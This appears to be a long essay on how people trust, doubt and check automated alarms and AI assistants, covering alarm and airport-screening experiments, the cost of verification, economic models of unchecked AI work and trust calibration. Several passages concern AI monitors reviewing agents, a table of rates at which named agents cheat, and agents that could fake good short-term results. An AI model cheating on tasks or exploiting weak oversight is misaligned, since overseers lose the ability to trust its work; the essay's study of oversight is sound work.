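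In the first experiment, participants could not check the alarms. For 35 of them, at most half of the alarms were true. By the second half of the experiment, 16 of these 35 ignored at least 90% of the alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and 3 responded to nearly all. Missing a fault and reworking a sound container carried the same penalty, so when most alarms were false, participants scored best by ignoring them all. Manzey and colleagues therefore call the cry-wolf effect a rational choice in this setting, though not from a safety standpoint.

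The second experiment let participants check whether an alarm was true, which took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Participants whose alarms were false nine times in ten checked nearly all of them and made the right decision after 98% of alarms. The figure was 87% for participants whose alarms were true nine times in ten, because they often acted without checking. This result favours the opposite view, that distrust improves people's decisions by making them check. But checking took time from their other work. Among participants with the less reliable alarms, those who could check completed about 61 orders on average, compared with about 75 in the first experiment.

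Nearly doubling the time for a check, to about 14 seconds, made little difference, but giving participants a third task had a much larger effect. When nine in ten alarms were false, these busier participants ignored most alarms, and 3 of the 12 ignored more than 90%. When three in ten alarms were true, checking remained the most common response. People seem to ignore most alarms when they have a lot of other work and true alarms are very rare, as in many monitoring jobs.

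How often people check a doubtful system also depends on how high they think the stakes are. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer had 72 students search blurry pictures for the digit 3 with help from a cueing system. They told some students that they were screening for cancer and others that they were sorting two types of tissue, but scored everyone's answers the same way. Students could look again for a small penalty. When the system was prone to false alarms, students who thought they were screening for cancer looked again more often than any other group, and those who thought they were sorting tissue did so least often.

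Schuler combined 22 studies in which people used an imperfect alarm while doing another task. When the share of true alarms was ten percentage points higher, people responded without checking about seven points more often and checked about five points less often. So less accurate alarms seem to lead to more checking on average. But the figure for checking comes from only three of the 22 articles, and an average doesn't show whether some people gave up checking.

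### Airport screeners

Evidence from professionals is less encouraging. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) reports a test of 122 airport security screeners on simulated X-ray images of cabin baggage. Software drew a red frame around anything that might be explosive, and the screener decided whether the bag needed a further search. One version of the software flagged 20% of harmless bags, and about 30% of its alarms were true. Screeners using it ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets.

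These difficult targets were bare explosives, which lack the wires and detonators that screeners learn to recognise. According to the lead author's summary in CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of a Swiss security research centre, the software alone caught 86% of explosives. Searching every flagged bag would therefore have been safer than letting trained screeners decide which alarms to believe.

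The screeners' doubt was well matched to the alarm's record, but they still let explosives through. They acted on 28% to 32% of alarms when about 30% were true, and on 48% when about half were. They were also better than chance at picking out the true alarms, and they cleared most of the false ones, which spared many passengers a search.

At real checkpoints, explosives appear in only 1% to 2% of images, even counting the fake ones airports add to test their staff. At that rate, only about 4% to 8% of the same software's alarms would be correct.

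In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners looked for bombs hidden in laptops and other electronic devices, aided by software that caught 75% of the bombs. When the devices were in separate trays, screeners ignored 42% of the true alarms and missed 60% of the bombs that the software had not flagged. When the devices were inside bags, they ignored 54% and missed 82%, so they found about 39% of all the bombs, just over half of what they could have found by searching every flagged bag.

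Huegli and colleagues think screeners missed bombs the software hadn't flagged because they trusted it too much when it raised no alarm. That may be part of it, but bombs inside packed bags are also hard to see, and no group searched those bags without the software. Either way, screeners can doubt a system's alarms without becoming more vigilant when it raises none. The screeners' answers to a trust questionnaire did not significantly predict how they responded to alarms or to their absence, which is another reason not to infer how people oversee a system from how much they say they trust it.

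### Doubt about everything

The same argument applies to claims in general. People protect themselves from falsehood through discernment, which means accepting correct claims more often than incorrect ones. General scepticism can reduce belief in both kinds of claim without improving discernment.

Suppose someone reads 100 claims, of which 90 are true, and believes 80% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. If a warning about misinformation makes this reader a quarter less likely to believe any claim, true or false, they will believe 54 true claims instead of 72, and 3 false claims instead of 4. The reader avoids one false belief but loses 18 true ones. That could still be worthwhile if the false claim were dangerous enough, but a reader who could tell the claims apart would not have to give up the true ones. In Peters and Scharlau's experiments, an instruction to be cautious reduced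 the benefit of good advice without clearly protecting people from bad advice, which suggests that this worry is realistic for AI.

General doubt also helps people who have something to hide. Once everyone knows that recordings can be faked, a politician caught on a genuine recording can call it a fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Similarly, if an AI monitor found real misconduct by one of a company's agents, the company could respond that AI monitors are often wrong. That would be true, and people who already distrusted all AI output would find it persuasive.

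The liar's dividend depends on the audience having no good way to check whether a denial is true. A log of the agent's actions that outsiders can inspect would make it much harder for the company to deny what the agent did. The alarm experiments can't show how large the liar's dividend is, because nobody in them had a motive to dispute a true alarm.

### Whether the alarm is at fault

Defenders of distrust can reply that the problem is the alarm. Ignoring warnings that are nearly always false is a sensible response to the evidence, and urging people to trust the warnings would not make them more accurate. Manzey and colleagues' second experiment supports this reply, since the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when participants could check the warnings quickly and reliably, even though the alarm was no more accurate than before.

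Better detectors also help. CASRA reports that some newer baggage systems catch more than 80% of explosives while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless bags. But an organisation that reduces false alarms by making an existing detector less sensitive will miss more faults. In the 2020 experiment, the software that flagged only 5% of harmless bags caught about 60% of explosives instead of 86%.

Another option is to take the decision away from the person who doubts the alarm. Both research groups recommend this where fewer than half of the alarms are true and a miss would be serious. Screeners would have to send every flagged bag for a further search, much as airline pilots must follow the alerts of their collision-avoidance system. This works only if airports have enough capacity to deal with the alarms. CASRA judges that they could search 5% of bags without extra staff, but searching 20% would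 be impractical.

The reply is convincing about who deserves the blame, but it does not show that distrust strengthens oversight. The explosives get through whether the screener or the software is at fault. When faults are rare, most alarms from even a good system will be false, so people can have good reason to ignore the best warning system available.

### Alarms about AI

Experiments on alarms are hard to extrapolate to someone who discounts an assistant's answer about history or cooking, because that person has received an answer, not a warning. The experiments are more relevant to people who review problems that one AI system flags in another's work. These reviewers also face many flags, few of which may be serious, and usually have other work to do.

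Gray Swan's cheating rates can illustrate the base-rate problem. Suppose that a monitor flags 90% of the runs in which an agent cheats and 5% of honest runs:

| Agent | Runs with cheating | Alarms that are true | Silent runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 13% | 0.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 43% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 61% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 97% | 15% |

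The monitor is equally good in every row, but a reviewer would find its alarms nearly always right for Gemini 3.8 Flash and usually wrong for GPT-6.2 Astra. As agents become more honest, their overseers will have more reason to ignore alarms about them. This is a serious problem if the remaining cheating is rare but catastrophic, and a minor one if it is harmless.

Unlike a red light, an AI monitor can explain what it found. It might name the file an agent deleted or quote the instruction the agent broke, and the reviewer could confirm this in seconds. That would resemble the experiment in which a quick check nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect. But the checks in that experiment always revealed the truth, and reading a long piece of code might not. A monitor can also give a fluent explanation for a false alarm, which may take longer to dismiss than a red light.

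Flags can also do harm by pointing to the wrong place. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which airport screeners used explosives-detection software. The software sometimes framed a harmless object in a bag that had a gun or knife elsewhere. The screeners knew this could happen, but still missed more knives than screeners whose false alarms appeared only on harmless bags. An AI reviewer that flags a trivial fault in one part of a program could similarly draw a programmer's attention away from a security hole in another.

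## The case that the cost of checking matters more than trust

In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared once people could check an alarm in a few seconds. The alarm's record was as poor as before, so an improved record can't explain the change.

Results like this support a third view, that whether people check depends mostly on how hard checking is, not on trust. On this view, people check when it saves them more time and trouble than it takes, and their attitudes follow from that. A programmer who can test code in seconds can like an assistant that is often wrong, while someone who would need a week to confirm an answer will probably say that they don't trust it. The way to strengthen oversight would then be to make checking easier, or to make errors more consequential for the people who could catch them.

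In the earlier model, checking is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents (q × d × L) is greater than its cost (c). Halving the cost of a check has the same effect on this comparison as doubling the error rate a person expects. But cost varies far more than expected error rates do: one person might expect an error in every fifty answers and another in every five, a tenfold difference, while some checks take a second and others take weeks.

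If checks are free and perfect, trust hardly matters. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of someone who classifies images correctly 80% of the time and gets help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If this person can see at a glance whether the AI is right, they can accept its few correct answers and do the rest themselves. Their accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%, even though the AI is too unreliable to trust.

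### Mazes with a cheap check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this view in five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the error.

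Vasconcelos and colleagues measured over-reliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. Drawing the route made no clear difference in small mazes (10 squares by 10), which people could easily solve. It reduced over-reliance in large ones (50 by 50), where following a line is much less work than finding a way out. The researchers had predicted both results, but they had also expected a benefit in medium mazes and did not find one.

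They then gave some participants the same route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". This worked no better than giving no explanation, presumably because matching the words to the maze took so much effort. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than 1 cent.

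This is good evidence that the cost of checking affects whether people check. It can't show that cost matters more than trust, because the researchers deliberately kept trust out of the experiment. They did not tell participants how accurate the AI was and gave no feedback after the training rounds. A fairer comparison would vary both the cost of checking and what people believe about the AI's reliability.

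The blue line lowered c by saving time, but it raised d too, by making errors much easier to find. The explanations were also unrealistically helpful because every wrong answer came with a visible fault, whereas a real assistant can give a convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

### Explanations that settle the question

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They reviewed 29 experiments to see whether people given AI explanations did better than either people or the AI alone. They did in all five experiments where the explanations made verification possible, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its stated confidence.

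The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves, presumably knowing the results, and one of the five is the maze research. The tasks also differed, since most of the five involved answering questions or solving puzzles, while many of the others involved predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. The explanations may have failed in the prediction tasks because nobody could have verified the answer.

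Two of their examples show what they mean by verification. Suppose an AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights the sentence praising the special effects. The highlight shows what influenced the AI, but the review goes on to call the film terrible, so the reader has to read all of it to find the mistake. If the AI instead answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted source, the reader can confirm the answer by reading only the highlight.

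Whether an explanation settles a question also depends on the question. A drawn route can prove that an exit is reachable, but a route through a wall doesn't prove that the exit is unreachable. One route is also little help in finding the nearest of three exits, because the person would need to see the shortest route to each. Likewise, a link to one hotel doesn't help the traveller in the earlier holiday example compare it with the others.

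### What programmers say they trust

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* suggests that many people who use AI at work already think in these terms. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked how much respondents trust the output of AI tools in their work, and received 14,304 answers:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
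| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Nearly half of respondents chose the answer that makes trust depend on the cost of checking. Another third chose answers that make it depend on what is at stake, which is roughly L in the model. Only about one in five chose an answer with neither condition. But the survey included these conditions in its answer options, and it measured what respondents said about trust, not how often they check.

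Stack Overflow describes the result as a huge increase in trust, from 31% in 2025 to 87% in 2026. The two surveys used different questions, so they don't measure a change in trust. The 87% includes everyone who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks or only when they can verify the output, and many of them might have given a less trusting answer to a different question.

Stakes also affect whether people check AI answers outside programming. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% said a high-stakes subject prompted them to double-check an AI's answer. More people, 52.2%, said they checked before passing information on to others, so some people seem to consider other people's losses as well as their own.

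### When work gets cheaper faster than checking

If cost decides how much people check, oversight could weaken even if nobody becomes more trusting. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, present an economic model of how this might happen. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

In their model, Catalini and colleagues rank tasks from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. Having an AI agent do task i costs i/K, where K combines computing power with the knowledge available to the agent. As K grows, every task gets cheaper to automate, and firms use agents wherever they cost less than a human worker.

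The cost of verifying a task is w × t / S, where w is the checker's wage, t is the time it takes for the true outcome to become known, and S is the checker's experience. That time can be milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler catches, or years for a bad investment. Firms check a task only if the cost is below B, the most they are willing to spend on checking it. More computing power does not directly reduce the cost of a human check, so this cost falls much more slowly than costs that computing power does reduce.

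Together the two costs divide work into four zones:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The danger is in the runaway risk zone, where agents do the work and nobody can afford to check it. Catalini and colleagues track this danger with a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to check. Suppose that firms can afford to check 40% of tasks, and that these are spread evenly across easy and hard tasks:

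| Cheap to automate | Affordable to check | Automated and checked | Automated and unchecked | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 12% | 18% | −10 |
| 90% | 40% | 36% | 54% | 50 |
| 90% | 30% | 27% | 63% | 60 |

Firms check three times as much AI work in the second row as in the first, so they have not become careless, but they also leave three times as much unchecked.

The third row shows what happens if checking then gets more expensive. Catalini and colleagues expect this increase because junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine tasks, which agents are taking over. In the simplest version of the model, experience is proportional to hours of practice. If agents take half of those hours and no training replaces them, experience eventually halves and every check costs twice as much. Experts' corrections also become training data, which makes more tasks cheap to automate.

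On this account, a firm may know that its agents' work is unreliable and use it anyway, because the firm keeps the savings and other people bear much of the loss from errors. A firm run by sceptics would face the same incentives, so distrust alone may not lead to more checking.

### How much of the model is measured

Catalini and colleagues derive the gap and its growth from assumptions rather than estimating either cost curve from data. They cite other researchers' measurements, including a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This fits the prediction about junior staff, but it doesn't measure people's ability to check.

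In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray reports that firms have mostly adopted AI where they can check its output quickly, as with summaries, images and code. The model predicts this pattern, though firms may also have adopted AI for those tasks because it was better at them.

Some of the predictions depend on the model's details. Catalini and colleagues assume that agents drift away from what people want whenever the gap is positive. In the first row of the example the gap is negative, so the model predicts no drift, even though 18% of tasks are automated and unchecked. They acknowledge that the gap can be negative and that the risk comes from unchecked work, but they still use the gap in their drift equation.

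The assumption about wages matters more. In the main model, the checker's wage stays fixed, so a loss of experience makes checks more expensive. In an extension, experts' wages rise faster than their experience, so a more experienced checker costs more per check. Taken literally, this would mean that a loss of experience makes checks cheaper, reversing the prediction about junior staff.

The biggest uncertainty is whether AI can do the checking. If it can, the cost of a check would fall with the cost of computing, and the gap might close. Catalini and colleagues think AI checking would create false confidence, because a checker trained on similar data would have similar blind spots. They represent this with a large penalty on AI checks, but the size of the penalty is an assumption. If an AI checker's mistakes were mostly unrelated to those of the AI it was checking, their pessimism would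 be much harder to justify.

### Checking only what matters

People who can't check everything might still do well by choosing carefully what to check. *PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) explores this by simulating 200 users reading online answers, half of which are written by AI. Each user has a limited amount of effort, learns how far to trust different sources, and decides whether to accept, check or discard each answer. Checks are 80% accurate at determining whether an answer is true.

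The table compares these users with two simpler kinds. The regret rate is effectively the share of answers that were false but that the user accepted.

| Simulated users | Answers checked | Regret rate in medicine and finance |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0% | 17.1% |
| Limited effort | 34.5% | 12.2% |
| Unlimited effort | 70.2% | 5.1% |

Zerhoudi writes that users with limited effort got 94% of the high-stakes benefit with 49% of the checking. The 49% is correct, but the 94% does not match the results. Unlimited effort reduced the regret rate by 12.0 percentage points and limited effort reduced it by 4.9, which is about 41% of the benefit.

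One likely reason is that the simulated users judge answers in order and, once they run out of effort, accept the rest unchecked. A user who saved effort for the most doubtful medical answers might do much better. The simulation shows what follows from Zerhoudi's rules, and real people may behave differently.

Another simulation suggests that users' influence on one another matters as well as the cost of checking. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulates 400 users who can solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it. With a poor AI and hard tasks, a score for harm from unchecked answers rises from about 0.30 to 0.51 when seeing others accept answers unchecked influences users. Making other people's checks visible reverses this, but cutting the cost of a check by three quarters does not reduce users' losses.

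But Biswas gives the two remedies very different strengths. In the simulation, where a correct answer is worth 1, seeing everyone else check makes checking more attractive by 1.0, while lowering the cost of checking adds at most 0.15. The result may reflect these settings more than the relative importance of example and cost.

### Cheap checks can be shallow

The strongest objection is that a quicker check may also be a worse one. *HoT* (2025) describes a test of highlights that link an AI's reasoning to the facts it used from the question. People took about 47 seconds to judge an answer with highlights and 62 seconds without them. The highlights also made them more likely to accept the answer. With highlights, people accepted about 84% of correct answers but caught only 55% of wrong ones.

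Speed alone is a poor measure of a checking tool. In the earlier model, a check cost 5 and found 60% of errors. Suppose a new tool reduces the cost to 3.75, but people using it find only 45% of errors. The break-even error rate is still about 4.2%, so users are as willing to check as before. Yet among 10,000 checked outputs, 500 of them wrong, they would find 225 errors instead of 300.

Links to sources have a similar weakness. In the Stack Overflow survey, 93% of those who answered a question about sources said it was at least somewhat important for AI answers to cite them. According to *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), an experiment by Kim and colleagues found that sources helped people reject wrong answers, while explanations made them accept more answers, both right and wrong. But *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points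 out that a citation does not show which parts of a summary are likely to be wrong. The reader still has to choose what to look up and decide whether the source supports it.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tried to make checking AI answers easier with an interface that breaks an answer into separate claims, matches each one to evidence in scientific papers, and marks claims that have no support. They asked 26 researchers to edit AI-written text using this interface and a simpler one with ordinary citations. The researchers trusted the AI less after using the new interface, but they kept about as much of its text.

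This result partly supports the view that trust is not what matters, since trust fell but behaviour stayed the same. It also shows that better evidence does not always make checking easier. Participants found the interface cluttered and were short of time. If reading the evidence takes as much effort as rewriting the text, people have little reason to read it.

Evidence that looks helpful can make people less careful. *VArify* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which experts in knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) put too much trust in wrong AI answers that came with visualisations.

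### Outputs with no cheap check

Some outputs have no quick or easy check. Fok and Weld note that nobody can verify a prediction about reoffending by looking at a defendant's file, because the outcome depends partly on things that haven't happened yet. Catalini and colleagues make the same point about corporate strategy and economic policy, where it may take years to find out whether a decision was right. They warn that such work is easy to fake, since an agent can produce good quarterly figures while causing losses that only appear later.

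Checking an AI's answer may also be harder for some people than for others. *Alignment Debt* (2025) describes how paywalls, unreliable connections and the price of mobile data make verification harder in poorer places. It also cites a large survey in which users in emerging economies were more likely to worry about accuracy than those in advanced economies. Some of the people who doubt AI most may therefore also have the most difficulty checking it.

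## The case for matching trust to reliability, and why trust overshoots

A fourth view is that people should trust an assistant as much as its reliability on the task warrants, and that neither more trust nor more distrust is a sensible goal in itself. Researchers call trust that matches reliability calibrated.

Matching trust to reliability is hard to dispute as an ideal, but it is less clear that people can do it. They learn about an assistant mainly from the errors they notice, which may be a small share of the errors it makes, and they may overreact to some and underreact to others. Their trust could then settle at the wrong level, or rise too high and then fall too low.

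### Two mistakes with different costs

The standard account of calibration is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which reviewed research on trust in people, organisations and machines. It gives examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

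Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities "overtrust", and trust that falls short of them "distrust". Distrust in their sense is always a mistake. Someone who gives little weight to an unreliable assistant has calibrated trust, even though most people would say they distrust it. So some of the disagreement between this view and the case for distrust is only about words.

One of the two mistakes can lose much more value than the other. In the earlier example, a check costs 5 and finds 60% of errors, a correct output is worth 30, and relying on a wrong one costs 200. The table shows what users with different beliefs would do and how much value they would lose per output compared with the best choice.

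| True error rate | Rate the user believes | What the user does | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | Accepts | 1 |
| 5% | 10% | Checks | 0 |
| 5% | 30% | Does without | 19.5 |
| 20% | 2% | Accepts | 19 |
| 20% | 10% | Checks | 0 |
| 20% | 30% | Does without | 3 |

Too much doubt is the worse mistake when the assistant is good, and too much trust is worse when it is poor. The user who believes the error rate is 10% is wrong in both cases but loses nothing, because checking is the best choice for any error rate between about 4.2% and 22.7%. People can therefore make good decisions with imprecise beliefs, as long as those beliefs put them on the right side of these limits.

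### Right on average, wrong in each case

Trust can match a system's average reliability and still be a poor guide, so Lee and See add two more requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor when a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is high when a person's trust is in a particular function of the system rather than the whole.

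Suppose an assistant is right 99% of the time on common questions, which make up nine-tenths of what a user asks, and 59% of the time on obscure ones, for an average of 95%. A user who knows only the average should check every answer, which yields a value of 19.5 per question. A user who can tell the two kinds of question apart should accept the common answers unchecked and look elsewhere for the obscure ones, which yields about 24.9.

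An assistant's reliable answers are hard to tell from its unreliable ones. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that language models often present invented content as fluently and confidently as facts. It is useful to know that an assistant is wrong one time in twenty, but a person who knows this still can't tell which answer to doubt.

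### How often a good monitor looks

The psychologist Neville Moray proposed a similar standard for behaviour in 2003. On his account, an operator is complacent only if they check the system less often than an optimal monitor would, and sceptical only if they check it more often. A missed fault doesn't prove complacency, because even an optimal monitor has other work to do and will sometimes be looking elsewhere.

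A simple model suggests how often to check for faults. Suppose that faults arise λ times an hour, that each hour of an unnoticed fault does harm h, and that a check takes effort c and always reveals a fault, with harm and effort measured in the same units. Someone who checks every T hours spends c/T in effort an hour. A fault goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so faults do about λhT/2 in harm an hour. The sum of effort and harm is lowest when T = √(2c/(λh)).

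Suppose an AI agent goes wrong once every 100 hours, each hour that nobody notices adds a loss of 40 units, and each check adds 5. The best interval between checks is five hours, which gives a total loss of 2 units an hour. A complacent monitor who checks every ten hours and a sceptical one who checks every two and a half hours both raise the total to 2.5. If the agent became four times as reliable, the best interval would only double, which is a reason not to reduce checks in proportion to an assistant's improvement.

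Moray's standard is difficult to apply in practice. According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, the optimal rate is very hard to define rigorously. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts to define it for a flight simulation with one automated task. Unlike in the example above, the best strategy in that model doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is. When applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model gave a higher penalty to the monitoring of people who had constant, highly reliable automation. This supports the idea that such automation makes people complacent, but the result depends on the penalties the researchers assigned.

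### When errors count for more than successes

People's trust in a system does seem to respond to what the system is like. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) combines results from dozens of studies and reports that trust had a correlation of 0.41 with features of the automation and only 0.16 with features of the user. In comparisons between groups, however, the two kinds of feature had effects of almost the same size. Even a correlation of 0.41 leaves most of the variation in trust unexplained, and the automation's features presumably include more than its reliability.

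One possible reason trust matches reliability only loosely is that people give errors more weight than successes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called one version of this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, describe it as a sharp fall in trust after a few visible errors, beyond what would be justified by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs from evidence. People may then reject an algorithm even when it is better than the alternative.

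A sharp fall in trust can also be reasonable. Someone who believed an assistant never made mistakes learns a lot from the first one. We can't call the reaction excessive without knowing what the person believed beforehand and how good the alternatives were.

As an illustration, put trust on a scale from 0 to 1, where calibrated trust equals the share of outputs that are correct. Suppose that each success moves trust 5% of the way up to 1, and each failure moves it 30% of the way down to 0. If the assistant is right with probability p and trust is T, the expected change after each output is 0.05p(1 − T) − 0.30(1 − p)T. Setting this to zero gives the level at which trust settles on average:

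T = 0.05p / (0.05p + 0.30(1 − p))

For an assistant that is right 95% of the time, this comes to 0.76. The gap is wider at middling levels of reliability:

| Reliability | Average trust |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.94 |

Trust also keeps moving around this average. If the 95% reliable assistant makes exactly one error in every 20 outputs, trust climbs to about 0.85, drops to 0.59 after the error, and then climbs again. The user's trust is always too low, because the assistant's reliability stays at 95% throughout, though an observer might describe the user as swinging between trust and distrust.

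### When most errors go unnoticed

The first illustration assumes that the user notices every error. Suppose instead that the user gives successes and failures equal weight, but notices only 40% of errors and counts the rest as successes. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, the user sees only two of the five errors in every 100 outputs, so the assistant appears to be right 98% of the time and the user's trust settles at 0.98.

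The two biases move trust in opposite directions. A user who notices 40% of errors and reacts to them as strongly as in the first illustration would settle at a trust level of about 0.89. If the same user noticed only 17% of errors, trust would settle at 0.95, the correct level. This user would look perfectly calibrated in a survey, but only because the two biases cancel out. A new tool that made errors easier to see would push the user's trust too low.

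How many errors people notice depends partly on how much they check. Take the same assistant, and suppose that checks find 60% of errors and that the user never notices the others:

| Outputs checked | Errors noticed per 100 outputs | Apparent reliability |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 97% |
| Two-thirds | 2 | 98% |
| One-third | 1 | 99% |
| None | 0 | 100% |

The less people check, the better the assistant looks, which gives them a reason to check even less. Suppose a user checks everything and finds 3 errors in every 100 outputs. Each error would have cost $200, so a check saves $6 on average and costs $5, and the user keeps checking. Then, in a busy week, the user checks only two-thirds of the outputs and finds 2 errors per 100 outputs produced, although the assistant is as error-prone as before. If the user counts the unchecked outputs as correct, a check now seems to save only $4, which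 is less than it costs, so the user cuts back further and finds even fewer errors.

The mistake is to count the errors found per output instead of per check. The rate per check is still 3 in 100, and checking is still worthwhile. An employer could avoid this mistake by having staff check a random sample of outputs and record the results, but most people who use an assistant on their own keep no such record.

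Unnoticed errors may come to light later, for example when a client complains. Suppose the user then goes back to checking everything and finds three errors in every 100 outputs. Having not seen these errors before, the user might conclude that the assistant has become worse and abandon it, even though it is as reliable as ever. Judging by visible errors could therefore make trust overshoot first upwards and then downwards.

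Low trust can sustain itself too, since someone who stops using an assistant won't see it succeed. Ibrahim and colleagues worry about another feedback loop, in which people who depend on AI lose the skills they need to judge when to trust it.

### Doctors at high and low trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) measured how people's trust in an AI related to their use of its advice. Participants worked through 30 problems in a row. On each one, they gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Some participants were laypeople answering school science questions, and others were doctors choosing among four diagnoses for synthetic patients. The doctors were right 74% of the time without advice, and the AI was right 71% of the time.

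The analysis covers cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. When doctors' trust was high, they switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The science questions showed the same general pattern.

This fits the calibration view, since high and low trust each came with a characteristic mistake. The same pattern would also appear if trust simply made people accept more advice, whether correct or wrong. Peters and Scharlau's participants who reported more distrust likewise resisted more wrong advice and gained less from correct advice. In both studies, changing people's level of trust might only replace some mistakes with others.

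It is also unclear how much trust contributed to these differences. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped doctors' decisions by the trust each doctor had last reported, rather than assigning doctors to high or low trust. A doctor who found the cases hard would have had good reason to trust the AI more, and might have accepted more wrong diagnoses just because the cases were hard. The study included only 20 doctors, so a few unusual ones could have changed the percentages considerably.

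### An assistant that responds to trust

If too much or too little trust leads to mistakes, an assistant might compensate for it. Srinivasan and Thomason tested an assistant that gave a short argument for its answer when the user's trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. They randomly assigned participants to this assistant, an unchanged one, or one that always gave explanations. GPT-4o wrote the explanations.

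When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced the rejection of correct advice by 13% to 31%, depending on the task. When trust was high, reasons for doubt reduced the acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23%. Final decisions became more accurate in both cases. Always giving supporting explanations worked less well and made the doctors less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw more misleading explanations stopped trusting them.

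When trust was high, a forced ten-second pause before the final decision reduced over-reliance. A ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low, perhaps because it gave people no new reason to believe the answer.

In a further test on the science questions, 60 people used a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, which is small and old by current standards. Half used the adaptive version.

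| When trust was low or high | Unchanged assistant | Adaptive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Correct advice rejected at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |

The results are promising, but the comparison includes only moments of low or high trust, and the explanations could change which users reach those moments. For example, if a good explanation restores a sensible user's trust, that user drops out of the low-trust group.

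The assistant also needs an estimate of how much the user trusts it. In the experiments, people reported their trust after every problem, which few would tolerate at work. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of each session instead. Their best method's estimates had a correlation of 0.51 with people's reports, but the method was poor at identifying moments of low or high trust. Estimates from a rule much like the one in the second illustration, which moves trust by the same fraction after a success or a failure, had a correlation of 0.43. Simple rules can show how biases might work, but they are a rough guide to any particular person.

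A more basic problem is that the treatment responds to the level of trust and ignores whether that level is justified. A user who rates their trust at 9 out of 10 for an assistant that is right 95% of the time does not need to trust it less. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing trust with the assistant's actual reliability in future work. They also warn that makers could use a model of the user's trust to manipulate people. For instance, a company that earns money from hotel bookings would have a commercial reason to reassure doubtful customers but not to make trusting ones more cautious.

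### One assistant, several tasks

Trust is harder to calibrate when one assistant does many things. A person may use the same product to correct grammar, plan a trip and identify an object in a photograph, and it may be much better at some of these tasks than at others. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are poor at predicting how well a language model will perform in one field from its successes and failures in another.

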